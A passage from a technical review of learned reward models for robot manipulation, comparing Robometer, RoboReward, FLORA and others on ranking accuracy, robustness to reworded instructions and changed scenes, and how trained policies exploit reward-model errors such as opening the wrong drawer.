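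Preference training may have moved Robometer some way towards B, but better ranking doesn't require a lower VOC. With failures added, VOC rose to 0.98, and in the new scenes it was slightly higher with preferences than without them. Liang and colleagues report one figure per setting, so variation between training runs could also explain part of the dip to 0.90.

### Failures made from noise

Adding failures had the largest effect on LIBERO-90, but the way Liang and colleagues made them complicates the result. For both the training and test tasks, they replayed successful demonstrations with random noise added to every action, so the model could learn to recognise noisy replays. Eight frames show little of the shaking, but they may show the gripper drifting off its usual path.

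When Liang and colleagues left out different-quality pairs in an ablation, tau on LIBERO-90 fell only from 0.92 to 0.89, compared with 0.74 for the version trained without failures. This may be because failures still appeared in the different-task pairs, where they would always be ranked lower. The model could then learn to give noisy replays low scores without comparing a success and a failure at the same task.

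The third version also had more than twice as many recordings as the others. A control with 1,929 extra successes would separate the benefit of including failures from that of having more data. Testing on failures from a half-trained policy would show whether the model recognises failure in general or only this kind.

### New scenes, one robot at a time

The new-scene recordings come from real robots, so they avoid the problem of noisy replays. Liang and colleagues recorded them at three universities, and none were in the training data of any model they compared. The table lists tau for each robot set, along with the number of recordings given in their dataset summary.

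| Robot set | Recordings | Progress labels only | Preferences added | Failures also added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Franka, University of Southern California (USC) | 24 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Koch, two arms | 150 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Trossen, two arms | 27 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| xArm | 36 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Franka, MIT | 304 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| SO-101 | 30 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.87 |

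Both additions improve the ranking on all six sets, which is more convincing than the averages because some sets are small. Adding failures helps less here than on LIBERO-90. This is consistent with the concern about noisy replays, but real failures are also more varied and probably harder to recognise.

The overall tau of 0.64 weights each set equally. Weighting by the number of recordings lowers it to about 0.58, because the model does worse on the two largest sets.

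These recordings also allow a rough check of whether training on comparisons influences the deployed reward. The preference head correctly orders 82.5% of pairs that differ in quality. If there are no ties, the progress head's tau of 0.64 means that it orders 82% of pairs correctly. The progress head therefore ranks attempts about as well as the preference head, which is trained on comparisons, even though most failures have no progress label.

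Liang and colleagues also trained a version that scored each video separately and used the Bradley-Terry loss. Its tau was only 0.33, barely above the 0.31 for progress labels alone, although its success–failure gap was three times as large. They attribute the joint version's advantage to its ability to compare two videos directly. If the result holds up in repeated runs, the benefit of preference labels depends partly on how the network compares the videos.

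### What the pretrained backbone contributes

Liang and colleagues enlarged ReWiND's network to 500 million parameters and trained it on preference and failure data, but it still did poorly in both tests. They conclude that a large pretrained VLM is essential for transfer.

The two models differ in several ways. ReWiND's network is an eighth of Robometer's size and keeps its image and text encoders fixed. Those encoders are pretrained too, but separately, so the network has to learn from robot data how words relate to images. Training Qwen's architecture from random weights would isolate the effect of pretraining. Still, the gap is very large, and the same recordings and kinds of supervision weren't enough for the smaller network to match Robometer.

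Pretraining alone wasn't enough either. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned both Qwen3-VL-4B and Robometer on RoboFAC, a collection of about 10,700 robot attempts, most of them failures.

| Model | VOC | Tau |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robometer, no fine-tuning | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Qwen learned to output rising scores but hardly learned to rank attempts. Robometer ranked them better than Qwen did, even before any training on RoboFAC data. The reported fine-tuning lasted only 500 steps of eight examples each, and Qwen's prediction heads started from random values, so longer training might narrow the gap.

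Later general models may need less robot training. In FLORA's tests, GPT-6 Astra reached a tau of 0.82 on recordings from the Robometer project.

### Which pairs help, and whether the instruction matters

Liang and colleagues also removed each kind of pair in turn.

| Pairs left out | LIBERO-90: tau | New scenes: tau | New scenes: success–failure gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
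| Different-task | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Different-quality | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Rewound | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.15 |

Rewound pairs matter most in both tests. They are also the easiest to produce, since one can be made from any successful demonstration without a person labelling a failure.

Different-task pairs should mainly teach the model to use the instruction, but tau doesn't measure this because it covers only attempts scored under the correct instruction. Removing these pairs lowers tau from 0.64 to 0.56 in the new scenes, so they help with ranking quality. Tests with mismatched instructions would measure their effect on the use of language, but Liang and colleagues report those tests only for the complete model.

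One of those tests pairs videos with instructions in a matrix, using tasks that Liang and colleagues drew at random from the new scenes. The matching pairs, on the diagonal, stood out more clearly for Robometer than for the other models. Unlike Robometer's tau, this result requires the progress head to respond to language.

Shown videos of two different tasks and an instruction for one of them, Robometer's preference head chose the matching video 97.6% of the time. Accuracy was lowest on the Koch robot, at 89.8%. GPT-5 mini, prompted as in RL-VLM-F, averaged 65.1%, but it saw only the final frame of each video and could answer that there was no difference.

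As in VLP's two-task tests, recognising the object is usually enough to choose correctly. Robometer failed CriticHack's harder test, where the scene contains both a top and a middle drawer. Its different-task pairs train it to reject videos of a different task, but probably few of those pairs differ only in a single detail such as which drawer is involved.

### The same data as RoboReward

Robometer's full training set is more than 20 times as large as RoboReward's. To separate the effect of the method from that of the extra data, Liang and colleagues trained a version of Robometer on only RoboReward's 45,072 examples. In the new scenes, this version reached a tau of 0.55, compared with 0.50 for RoboReward 4B, which has the same base model, and 0.47 for RoboReward 8B.

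The average does not show how much the results differ by robot. Robometer was far better than RoboReward 4B on the two-armed robots, with a tau of 0.53 against 0.33 on Koch and 0.65 against 0.33 on Trossen. It was worse on all four single-armed sets, though only slightly on most. RoboReward gives only five grades, so it probably produces more ties, which this form of tau penalises.

On RoboRewardBench, the Robometer version trained on equal data had an average error of 0.75, compared with 0.85 for RoboReward 4B. With the full training set, Robometer's error was 0.72, according to Liang and colleagues' project page. RoboReward 8B had a lower error, 0.67.

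So the equal-data comparison is only modest evidence for Robometer's method. It also doesn't isolate the effect of preferences, because Robometer learns a progress value for every frame while RoboReward learns one grade per video. The steady gains within Robometer's own experiments are stronger evidence that training on comparisons helps. With the full training set, Robometer matches RoboReward 4B on one robot set and beats it on the other five.

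### Learning two LIBERO-90 tasks

Liang and colleagues used the versions trained only on LIBERO to train policies from scratch on two LIBERO-90 tasks, closing the top drawer and closing the microwave. They chose tasks that a policy can eventually learn from a success signal alone, so the experiment measures how much less training a policy needs with each reward. Each result is the average of five training runs.

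The policy learned both tasks fastest with the version that had preferences and failures, needing between a quarter and a half of the practice it needed with the success signal. The versions without failures also did worse than the full model on both tasks. This suggests that the better rankings help during learning, when the policy behaves unlike either the demonstrations or the noisy replays.

However, both tasks resemble parts of training tasks. LIBERO-Long includes putting a bowl in the bottom drawer and closing the drawer, and putting a mug in the microwave and closing the door. The reward model had already seen both kinds of closing movement, although as the last step of a longer task, so neither experiment tests an unfamiliar skill.

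### Policies on real robots

Liang and colleagues used Robometer to improve π0, a pretrained robot policy, on a real Franka arm. They compared Robometer with RoboReward 4B, using 20 test trials per result.

| Task | Before training | With RoboReward 4B | With Robometer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take a bowl from a dish rack and put it on the table | 20% | 55% | 85% |
| Put corn in a pot, then put the lid on | 20% | 20% | 70% |

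The reward models also determined when an attempt had succeeded, which a person or the simulator did in ReWiND's experiments. On the bowl task, 45 of RoboReward's 51 success detections were wrong, while all 18 of Robometer's were correct. RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot moved the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

These results make a strong practical case for Robometer, but they don't isolate the effect of comparisons. Its success head, which prevented most of the harmful errors, learns from labels for individual frames. When Liang and colleagues removed the success head in a separate ablation, tau in the new scenes fell only from 0.64 to 0.60, so the head contributes little to the ranking.

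Another experiment depended more directly on the instruction, because the robot had to put an ice cream on a pink plate in a scene with plates of several colours. A model called DreamZero generated six continuations as video, and Robometer's progress estimates determined which one the robot carried out. DreamZero alone usually chose the wrong plate. Adding Robometer raised success from 20% to 70% over ten trials. With so few trials the size of the gain is uncertain, but the result suggests that Robometer can sometimes use a colour word to choose between similar objects.

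### What was new in the tests

The two main test sets differ from the training data in different ways. LIBERO-90 uses the same robot and simulator as the training suites but different tasks. Liu and colleagues, who created LIBERO, define a task's goal as a set of conditions, such as the top drawer being open and the bowl being inside it. They intended LIBERO-90 for pretraining and LIBERO-Long for testing. Liang and colleagues instead trained on LIBERO-Long and tested on LIBERO-90, so their model could learn from tasks with several conditions and then judge tasks that contain some of those conditions separately. This overlap may explain much of the transfer.

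The new-scene set changes the surroundings, the cameras and some of the robots. The Koch, Trossen and SO-101 robots appear to be absent from RBM-1M, while Franka arms are common in it and were used for more than half of the test recordings. Tau averages 0.64 over the three new robots and 0.65 over the three familiar-robot sets. The tasks differ between sets, so this comparison can't rule out an effect of changing the robot, but there is no sign of a large one.

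It's less clear how many of the tasks in these scenes are new. They include folding a towel, stirring a pot and putting a bowl on a plate, and a million training entries probably contain close equivalents. Liang and colleagues guarantee only that the recordings are absent from training. The result is therefore better evidence of transfer to new scenes than to new tasks.

Qwen3-VL's pretraining data is another possible source of overlap. LIBERO has been public since 2023, so the data may include images or descriptions of its tasks. This could raise the scores of every version built on Qwen3-VL and account for part of their lead over ReWiND's network. It couldn't easily explain why adding preferences or failures helps, because the versions being compared all start from the same model. The new-scene recordings are less likely to have this problem, since Liang and colleagues collected them for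 the project.

Neither test set measures the effect of rewording an instruction. The closest evidence is a qualitative example in which a robot makes coffee by inserting a pod, closing the lid and placing a cup. Robometer's progress estimate stalled or sometimes fell during the task when the instruction was short, but rose steadily when it was more detailed. Both instructions describe the same goal, so the reward can depend on how much detail the user gives.

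## Rewards under reworded instructions: the RoboRMBench tests

In Robometer's coffee-making example, two descriptions of the same goal produced different progress estimates for the same video. Ideally, a reward would depend only on what the instruction means, however it is worded. If a robot has pulled the top drawer open, it should get the same score under "open the top drawer" as under "pull the top drawer open". The score should be much lower under "open the middle drawer", even though that instruction differs from "open the top drawer" by only one word.

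A model can easily have one property without the other. A model that ignores the instruction gives the video the same score all three times, so it is perfectly invariant and paraphrases cannot expose it. A model that lowers its score whenever a word changes is sensitive to the change to the middle drawer, but it also lowers its score for the harmless rewording, which paraphrases can expose.

### One video, about nine wordings

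Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, tested invariance on a large scale. Their benchmark, RoboRMBench, has 2,390 recordings of real robots with correct progress labels, and 21,673 checked paraphrases, or about nine per recording. The video stays the same while the wording changes in one of three ways:

- Lexical rewrites change the words. "Close the drawer" might become "shut the drawer".
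- Syntactic rewrites change the sentence structure. "Put the cup in the drawer, then close it" might become "close the drawer after putting the cup in it".
- Action-goal rewrites switch between an action and its result. "Close the drawer" might become "the drawer should be closed".

The last kind is probably the hardest to get right. If the drawer starts closed, a robot can satisfy "the drawer should be closed" without moving. Checking the paraphrases should remove most such cases.

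Jeung and colleagues found severe instability in both proprietary and open VLMs. Rewording an instruction could substantially change the progress estimate and even switch the verdict on identical behaviour between failure and success. The instability grew as the rewrites diverged from the original. Neither larger models nor explicit reasoning reliably reduced it. Reasoning may not reliably help because it starts from the instruction, so different wording may lead the model to look for different requirements.

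Rewording also affects VLMs' answers outside robot videos. *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition* (Trafton, 2025) tested VLMs on images of a few objects on a table, with questions such as whether one object is to the left of another, and found that logically equivalent descriptions could make the answers worse. *GridWM-Judge* found that harmless rewording also changes VLMs' success verdicts in simple simulated grid worlds, and suggests that the models often fail to track how actions change the scene. If so, the wording may determine the verdict when a model can't tell what happened in a video.

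### Why dedicated reward models are steadier

Reward models trained on robot trajectories were much more stable than general VLMs in RoboRMBench. This is encouraging for models such as Robometer, but the stability has at least two possible explanations. Training may have taught the models that many wordings describe the same behaviour. It may also have taught them to rely mostly on the video, because most robot recordings come with a matching instruction.

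The second explanation is plausible. In CriticHack's test, RoboReward-8B gave almost the same score for opening the wrong drawer as for opening the right one. A model that barely distinguishes "top" from "middle" could easily give stable scores when "open" becomes "pull open".

RoboRMBench's progress labels can't show whether a model uses the instruction, because every paraphrase describes the task that the recording is labelled for. A model that estimated progress well from the video alone could be accurate and stable across paraphrases. Adding instructions for other tasks in the same scene would help distinguish such a model from one that uses the instruction.

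Stability doesn't guarantee accuracy either. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested success detectors on 2,197 real manipulation attempts from 14 sources, and three-quarters of the failures occurred naturally. Fine-tuned detectors did worse than general-purpose VLMs. The models in the two benchmarks may differ, but it would be a mistake to choose a reward model based only on its RoboRMBench stability.

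### Shifted scores and reversed preferences

RoboRMBench measures how rewording an instruction changes a single trajectory's score, and whether the change crosses the line between failure and success. It doesn't measure whether rewording reverses the order of two trajectories.

Let Δ(v) be the change in video v's score when wording l becomes l̃:

Δ(v) = f(v|l̃) − f(v|l)

Suppose the model prefers v₁ to v₂ under the original wording, with a score gap of m. The gap under the new wording is

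m + Δ(v₁) − Δ(v₂)

The preference reverses only if Δ(v₂) − Δ(v₁) is greater than m. If both scores shift by the same amount, as they do when only the constant c(l) changes, the preference stays the same, however large the shift.

For example, suppose a successful attempt scores 0.80, a near miss scores 0.60, and any score above 0.70 counts as a success. One rewording lowers both scores by 0.20. The successful attempt still scores higher, but it no longer counts as a success. Another rewording changes the scores to 0.72 and 0.74, respectively. The average change is only 0.11, but the near miss now scores higher, and both attempts count as successes.

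Large score changes in RoboRMBench therefore don't prove that a model is useless for labelling comparisons. Small changes are more informative, because two scores that differ by m can switch order only if at least one of them moves by more than m/2. For example, if rewording never moves a model's scores by more than 0.05, it can't reverse a preference between attempts whose scores are more than 0.10 apart. Stable models should keep their preferences between attempts with clearly different scores, though not necessarily between close ones.

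The benchmark's findings matter most when a model's score is used directly as the reward or to decide when an attempt ends. A robot might stop too early when given one wording and keep going after it has succeeded when given another. If training uses many wordings, a learning algorithm that estimates the expected reward separately for each wording could subtract a change in score that is the same for every attempt, but not one that affects some attempts more than others.

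VLP's tests complement RoboRMBench's because they measure preferences rather than the level of the score. Short phrases and wrong colours barely changed VLP's accuracy, but those pairs were so easy that it could order them almost without the instruction. RoboRMBench could provide a harder test wherever it has several attempts at the same task. Pairing these attempts by their progress labels and measuring preference accuracy under each wording would require no new recordings.

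### Robot policies and the names of objects

Rewording also affects the policies that these rewards are meant to train. For *LIBERO-Para*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 4,092 paraphrases of the instructions in LIBERO-Goal, where every task starts from the same scene. The robot can't tell from the picture whether to turn on the stove or move the bowl, so it has to use the instruction. The seven policies they tested had all trained on the original wordings but not on the paraphrases.

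| Policy | Success, original wording | Success, paraphrases | Drop in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.8% | 76.0% | 22.8 |
| π0.5 | 97.6% | 71.4% | 26.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on four times as many tasks | 96.1% | 63.7% | 32.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on LIBERO-Goal | 97.9% | 64.7% | 33.2 |
| X-VLA | 97.8% | 62.1% | 35.7 |
| π0.5 with its VLM frozen | 78.6% | 39.1% | 39.5 |
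| VLA-Adapter | 98.2% | 46.3% | 51.9 |

Changing object names lowered success the most. OpenVLA-OFT trained on LIBERO-Goal succeeded 90.0% of the time when the paraphrase kept the object's name, and 41.7% when it used another name, such as "cooktop" for "stove". Training on more tasks didn't help, probably because each object still had only one usual name in the data. Indirect requests, such as "The stove is still off", lowered success less.

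Kim and colleagues then compared each failed movement with the average successful one, after aligning them for differences in speed. Between 79.5% and 95.5% of failures were further from that average than any successful attempt. Most of the failures were probably attempts at a different task rather than poor attempts at the right one.

Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, found that π0.5 turned on a LIBERO stove every time when told to "switch on the stove", but only 2% of the time when "hot plate" replaced "stove". A version of π0, an earlier model in the same series, was still sensitive to wording even with rephrased instructions in its training data. A single edit changed its success rate by up to 61 points.

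These figures don't predict how a reward model would behave. A policy has to find the "hot plate" before it moves, whereas a reward model watches a video in which the robot has already turned on the stove. The video makes it easier to guess what the unfamiliar name refers to, but it also lets the model ignore the name more easily. In LOReL's rewording test, where the score guided a planner, a new noun hurt performance no more than a new verb did. That test had only six tasks, so object names could still be a weakness in more varied scenes.

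LIBERO-Para's paraphrases would also need sorting before anyone used them to test a preference model. One of them is "Carefully turn on the stove". The word "carefully" makes no difference if a policy is judged only on success, but it is a good reason to prefer the gentler of two successful attempts, so a change in the model's preference could be correct.

### Training a model to score paraphrases alike

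More evidence about repairing this weakness comes from reward models for text. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 kinds of change to prompts and responses, including paraphrases, typing errors and added quotation marks. They mainly measured whether the model still ranked the better response higher. Quotation marks might justify a lower score, but if both responses have them, the order should stay the same. Some changes hardly affected this ranking but still altered the scores drastically, so scores can shift a lot without the ranking reversing.

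To make a model more stable, Wu and colleagues added a penalty to its training loss. For a prompt x, a response y with correct score s, and a paraphrased response ỹ, the loss is

(R(x, y) − s)² + α (R(x, y) − R(x, ỹ))²

The first term fits the correct score. The second penalises any difference between the scores of the two versions, and Wu and colleagues gave it a weight α of 10. The next table compares models trained with and without the second term. Its last column covers only paraphrases, while the "changed" figures cover all the kinds of change together.

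| Type of prompt | Without penalty: original → changed | With penalty: original → changed | Drop from paraphrases alone: without → with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% | 5.0 → 1.4 points |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% | 6.6 → 6.4 points |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% | 11.8 → 3.9 points |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% | 4.9 → 5.5 points |

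The penalty reduced the overall drop in accuracy in every category, even though training used only paraphrases. However, part of the reduction came from lower accuracy on the original text. On difficult chat, the drop roughly halved because accuracy rose by 3.6 points on changed text and fell by 4.2 on the original. On safety prompts, accuracy fell on both. Wu and colleagues argue that accuracy on the original benchmark partly reflects overfitting, so losing some of it may not matter. The gain on changed text in the three categories other than safety is stronger evidence that the penalty helps.

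The penalty also helped in practice. When each model selected the best of 64 responses, a language model judge preferred the stabilised model's choices in up to 59% of comparisons.

The same idea is easy to write down for a video preference model:

α (f(v|l) − f(v|l̃))²

If the scores under two wordings differ only by a constant, this penalty is α(c(l) − c(l̃))², so it pulls the scores together, which comparisons under a single instruction can't do. The penalty still wouldn't determine what score counts as success, because raising the scores for all wordings equally leaves it unchanged.

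But the results for text don't establish that this version would work. In a robot reward model, the video takes the place of the response and the instruction takes the place of the prompt, so a robot reward would need paraphrased prompts. Wu and colleagues paraphrased only the responses in training, which is more like showing the same attempt from another camera. They also tried paraphrasing the prompts, but this worked less well in preliminary experiments.

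A model can also bring the video penalty to zero by ignoring the instruction. The penalty would therefore have to be used together with comparisons in which the instruction determines the winner, such as opening the top drawer versus the middle drawer in the same scene. If a language model wrongly paraphrased "put the cup on the plate" as "put the cup by the plate", the penalty would train the reward model to treat the two as equivalent.

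Another option is to rewrite the instruction instead of changing the model. Cui measured a policy's success with many phrasings of a few tasks, then had a language model turn the results into 10 to 20 rules for rewriting new instructions. On twelve held-out tasks, the rules raised π0's success by a relative 16% to 27%. For a reward model, requests rewritten into the same standard sentence would get identical scores. The rewriter would have to keep details such as "top" and "carefully", because dropping them could give the same score to requests with different meanings.

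No published work in this literature tests either remedy on video preference models. A test could pair a video of a drawer closing with one of a drawer opening, like the test suggested for VLP, but use five wordings each of the instructions to close and open it. The model would pass only if it chose the right video for all ten wordings. A model that was right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would pass about 60% of such tests, so even occasional reversals would be easy to detect.

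## Changed scenes and policies trained against the model: FLORA, CriticHack and RRM-Bench-1K

A reward model that handles every wording of an instruction can still fail when the camera moves or a drawer is a different colour. It can also fail in a familiar scene once a policy trains on its scores, because the policy produces more of whatever behaviour the model overrates.

### A changed scene

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixels*, tried to make a reward robust to changes of scene by basing it on the positions of objects instead of on whole images. Their system, FLORA (unrelated to NVIDIA's FLORA models), learns a short computer program for each task from five successful demonstrations:

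1. A person or an object detector marks the important objects in one picture, such as the gripper and the box. A vision model finds the same objects at the start of each new recording, and a tracker follows points on them in three dimensions.
2. GPT-4.1 writes candidate programs that turn the relative positions of these points into a progress value φ.
3. An optimiser tunes the numbers in each program, such as distance thresholds. GPT-4.1 then revises the programs in light of the results.

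The finished program doesn't take an instruction as input, so FLORA isn't a language-conditioned model, and each new task needs new demonstrations. FLORA is still a useful comparison for models that learn from pixels.

FLORA rewards changes in progress instead of progress itself. If R is the success signal, the reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

R + γφ(s′) − φ(s)

With γ = 1, the φ terms over an attempt add up to the final progress minus the initial progress, so moving back and forth earns nothing. By a standard theorem, adding terms of this form leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever φ is. FLORA adds a bonus of the same form for reaching new levels of progress. The theorem only preserves the goal that R defines, so it doesn't support Xu and colleagues' conclusion that FLORA rules out reward hacking. On the real robot, R came from a classifier. If the classifier accepted the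 wrong object, the best policy would still exploit this mistake.

The simulated tests used eight Meta-World tasks, four simple and four with several stages. For each task, each reward function ranked ten successes, ten partial successes and ten random attempts. The table gives the rank correlation with Meta-World's own reward and, in brackets, the average gap between the rewards for successes and failures.

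| Scene | LIV, fine-tuned | Video-Language Critic | ReWiND | FLORA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.42 (0.27) | 0.01 (0.03) | 0.53 (0.16) | 0.80 (0.80) |
| Object and gripper moved 40 cm | 0.39 (0.17) | 0.07 (0.10) | 0.40 (0.03) | 0.57 (0.46) |
| Camera rotated 30° | 0.38 (0.12) | 0.10 (0.08) | 0.41 (0.03) | 0.67 (0.46) |
| Object colour and size changed | 0.39 (0.16) | 0.04 (0.02) | 0.45 (0.04) | 0.53 (0.32) |

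Xu and colleagues attribute the older models' poor results to visual overfitting. The rankings only partly support this. LIV's ranking hardly changes between scenes, Video-Language Critic's was already close to random in the ordinary scene, and FLORA's falls the most. The gaps are better evidence because ReWiND's shrinks from 0.16 to 0.03 or 0.04, which would leave a policy very little to learn from.

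Xu and colleagues chose the shifts and the baselines, and their choices favour FLORA. Video-Language Critic had only the five successful demonstrations per task, without the failed attempts its developers had used. The comparison left out Robometer and RoboReward, so it provides little evidence about how well large pretrained reward models work with a new camera angle.

Xu and colleagues then trained policies with each reward. In the ordinary scenes, FLORA's policies succeeded 96% of the time on the simple tasks and 42% on the difficult ones, the latter nearly double the best alternative's rate. They reused the same rewards in the shifted scenes for two tasks, pressing a button from above and pulling a lever. FLORA's policies learned under all three shifts, while those trained with the older rewards largely failed.

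The clearest evidence comes from a test in which a real Franka arm had to open a box. In the ordinary scene, policies trained with FLORA succeeded in all 20 trials after 20 minutes of practice, while those trained with ReWiND succeeded in 8 of 20 after 20 minutes and all 20 after 40 minutes. The next table shows successes out of 20 after 30 minutes of practice in changed scenes.

| Change | Success signal only | ReWiND | FLORA |
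| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Box moved 5 cm in each direction | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Box moved 10 cm in each direction | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Camera turned almost 45° | 0 | 2 | 15 |
| First new box | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Second new box | 0 | 0 | 17 |

These results cover only one task, but the differences are far too large to be chance variation between trials. A reward that can guide learning in the original scene may be nearly useless after the box moves 10 cm.

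Tracking objects appears to account for much of FLORA's robustness. When Xu and colleagues replaced the program with a neural network that used the same tracked points, the ranking score in the ordinary scene fell from 0.80 to 0.60. With objects moved, however, the network scored 0.52, close to the program's 0.57. The range of the demonstrations also matters. On the lever task, the ranking score with moved objects fell from 0.92 to 0.17 when the five demonstrations covered only an eighth of the range of positions. FLORA also depends on the objects being visible, and it penalises necessary backward steps, such as pulling out a jammed peg before trying again.

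### Why a policy finds the errors

Testing a reward model on recordings doesn't change the recordings, but training a policy on the model's scores makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the model overrates a mistake that is rare in the recordings, its test accuracy hardly drops, but training can make that mistake frequent.

A formula makes this precise. Many learning algorithms penalise a policy for moving away from its starting point π₀. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy produces a trajectory τ with probability proportional to

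π₀(τ) exp( r(τ)/β )

where r(τ) is the learned reward. When the penalty is strong, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all attempts. A mistake can therefore spread without scoring higher than success, as long as it scores higher than most of the behaviour it replaces.

*CriticHack* tests this prediction with Robometer and RoboReward-8B. In the main task, a simulated robot must open the middle of three drawers. Opening the upper drawer counts as a wrong-object failure. The reward models stay frozen while a policy trains for 5,040 attempts, and the simulator separately records which drawer opened.

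The table shows the three kinds of outcome when Robometer supplies the reward. The values in the calculated column come from the formula with β = 0.5, assuming every attempt earned the average reward for its kind of outcome.

| Outcome | Share before training | Average reward | Calculated share | Measured share after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Middle drawer opened | 17% | 0.64 | 30% | 27% |
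| Wrong drawer opened | 14% | 0.61 | 23% | 25% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 47% | 48% |

The value of β is chosen to give changes of about the right size, so the close match isn't independent confirmation. But it illustrates the mechanism: most early failures accomplish little and score low, and training replaces them with both successes and wrong-object failures.

The next table compares the changes under different rewards, in percentage points. The 95% intervals extend roughly three to five points either way.

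| Reward | Successes | Wrong-object failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robometer's success estimate | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's measure of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

By success rate alone, all four rewards appear to work. Training on the simulator's own measure barely changes the rate of wrong-object failures, so the learned rewards must be responsible for the increase in them.

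In this scene, the success detector that the published recipe uses to end attempts accepted 89% of wrong-object failures and only 73% of real successes. It had made no false detections in Robometer's own bowl experiment, so a detector's performance in one scene may be a poor predictor of its performance in another.

The problem also appeared when the team tested the simulation-trained policies on a real Franka arm, with 120 trials per reward. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% for the starting policy to 24.2% after training with Robometer, but only to 10.0% after training with the simulator's measure.

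### How good accuracy can hide the problem

Before training, Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. This is its preference accuracy on pairs of one success and one failure, and it seems good enough to justify using the model. But only 72 of the 424 failures, or 17%, involved the wrong drawer. On pairs of a success and a wrong-object failure, accuracy was 53.9%, close to guessing, while on pairs with other failures it was 91.4%. The overall figure is their weighted average:

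0.17 × 53.9% + 0.83 × 91.4% ≈ 85%

A model could rank every wrong-object failure above every success and still be about 76% accurate on these recordings. Preference accuracy is informative about policy training only if it is reported separately for the mistakes a policy might learn.

Training doesn't always make overrated mistakes more common, because the effect depends on which behaviours they compete with. In *CriticHack*'s second task, the robot has to stack a red cube on a block and ignore a similar cube. The starting policy chooses a cube by its position, so stacking the wrong cube mainly replaces stacking the right one. Robometer happened to score stacks higher when the cube came from one of the two positions. When the wrong cube was in that position, training raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69%. When the cubes were swapped, training eliminated wrong stacks and raised success to 88%.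 The team predicted both results before training, which strongly supports the explanation.

Stronger optimisation can lower the success rate. In a second drawer layout, 13 of the 16 attempts that Robometer scored highest were wrong-object failures. When a more aggressive algorithm concentrated on the highest-scoring behaviour, these failures came to dominate and the success rate dropped. Stopping early or penalising changes to the policy more heavily would slow this, but wrong-object failures increased from the beginning.

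The same reasoning gives a check to run before training. Someone labels a few hundred attempts by the starting policy and compares the average reward for a particular mistake with the average for the attempts it could replace. The prediction was right in all nine of the team's main studies, and in seven of them it was made before training. The check takes far less work than labelling every training attempt, but someone has to think of the mistake in advance, and the starting policy has to make it often enough to measure.

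### Behaviour that looks like progress

Handling the wrong object is one of several mistakes that resemble success. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) tested three reward models against people's judgments of real robot attempts. The models were ReWiND; a GPT-5 version of GVL, the shuffled-frame method by Ma and colleagues; and Robo-Dopamine, a VLM fine-tuned to estimate progress. They matched 72% to 77% of human preferences on picking and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% on using tools.

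Some of this disagreement may come from the scoring method. Tian and colleagues summed each model's rewards over all the frames of an attempt. If a model estimates progress rising from 0 to 1, a 200-frame attempt gets about twice the total of a 100-frame one, even if both end equally well. Ranking attempts by their final estimates might give better agreement.

Their individual examples don't have this problem. In one, the instruction is to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The robot hits the bowl with the lid, yet all three models give high rewards. In another, a robot pours nuts from a cup and spills some beside the plate, while the rewards from ReWiND and GVL continue to rise. In both videos, the robot makes visible progress towards the named goal while doing something the user would object to. Training a policy on such rewards would do little to make it more careful.

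### Four contrasts on real recordings

For their survey of 114 methods, Liang and colleagues also built RRM-Bench-1K, which covers more kinds of mistakes. It contains 1,117 videos of learned policies attempting 52 tasks on five types of robot. Annotators marked when each part of a task was completed or undone, which gives a correct task state for every moment. The benchmark groups difficult cases into four contrasts:

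- Motion without effect: the robot makes the right movement but nothing changes, as when it wipes a table with an empty gripper.
- Broken constraint: the robot handles the wrong object, or puts the right one in the wrong place.
- Achievement later lost: the robot completes part of the task and then undoes it, for example by knocking over a shelf it has filled.
- Missing view: the camera doesn't show the part of the scene that determines success.

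Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators, including general VLMs and specialised reward models. One test measures whether a model lowers its estimate when the task state gets worse from one second of video to the next. The next table reports an F1 score for detecting these falls, which combines the share of predicted falls that are real with the share of real falls that the model predicts. A perfect score is 1. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 are general VLMs that received each video's frames in order.

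| Model | Motion without effect | Broken constraint | Achievement lost | Missing view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robometer | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.24 |

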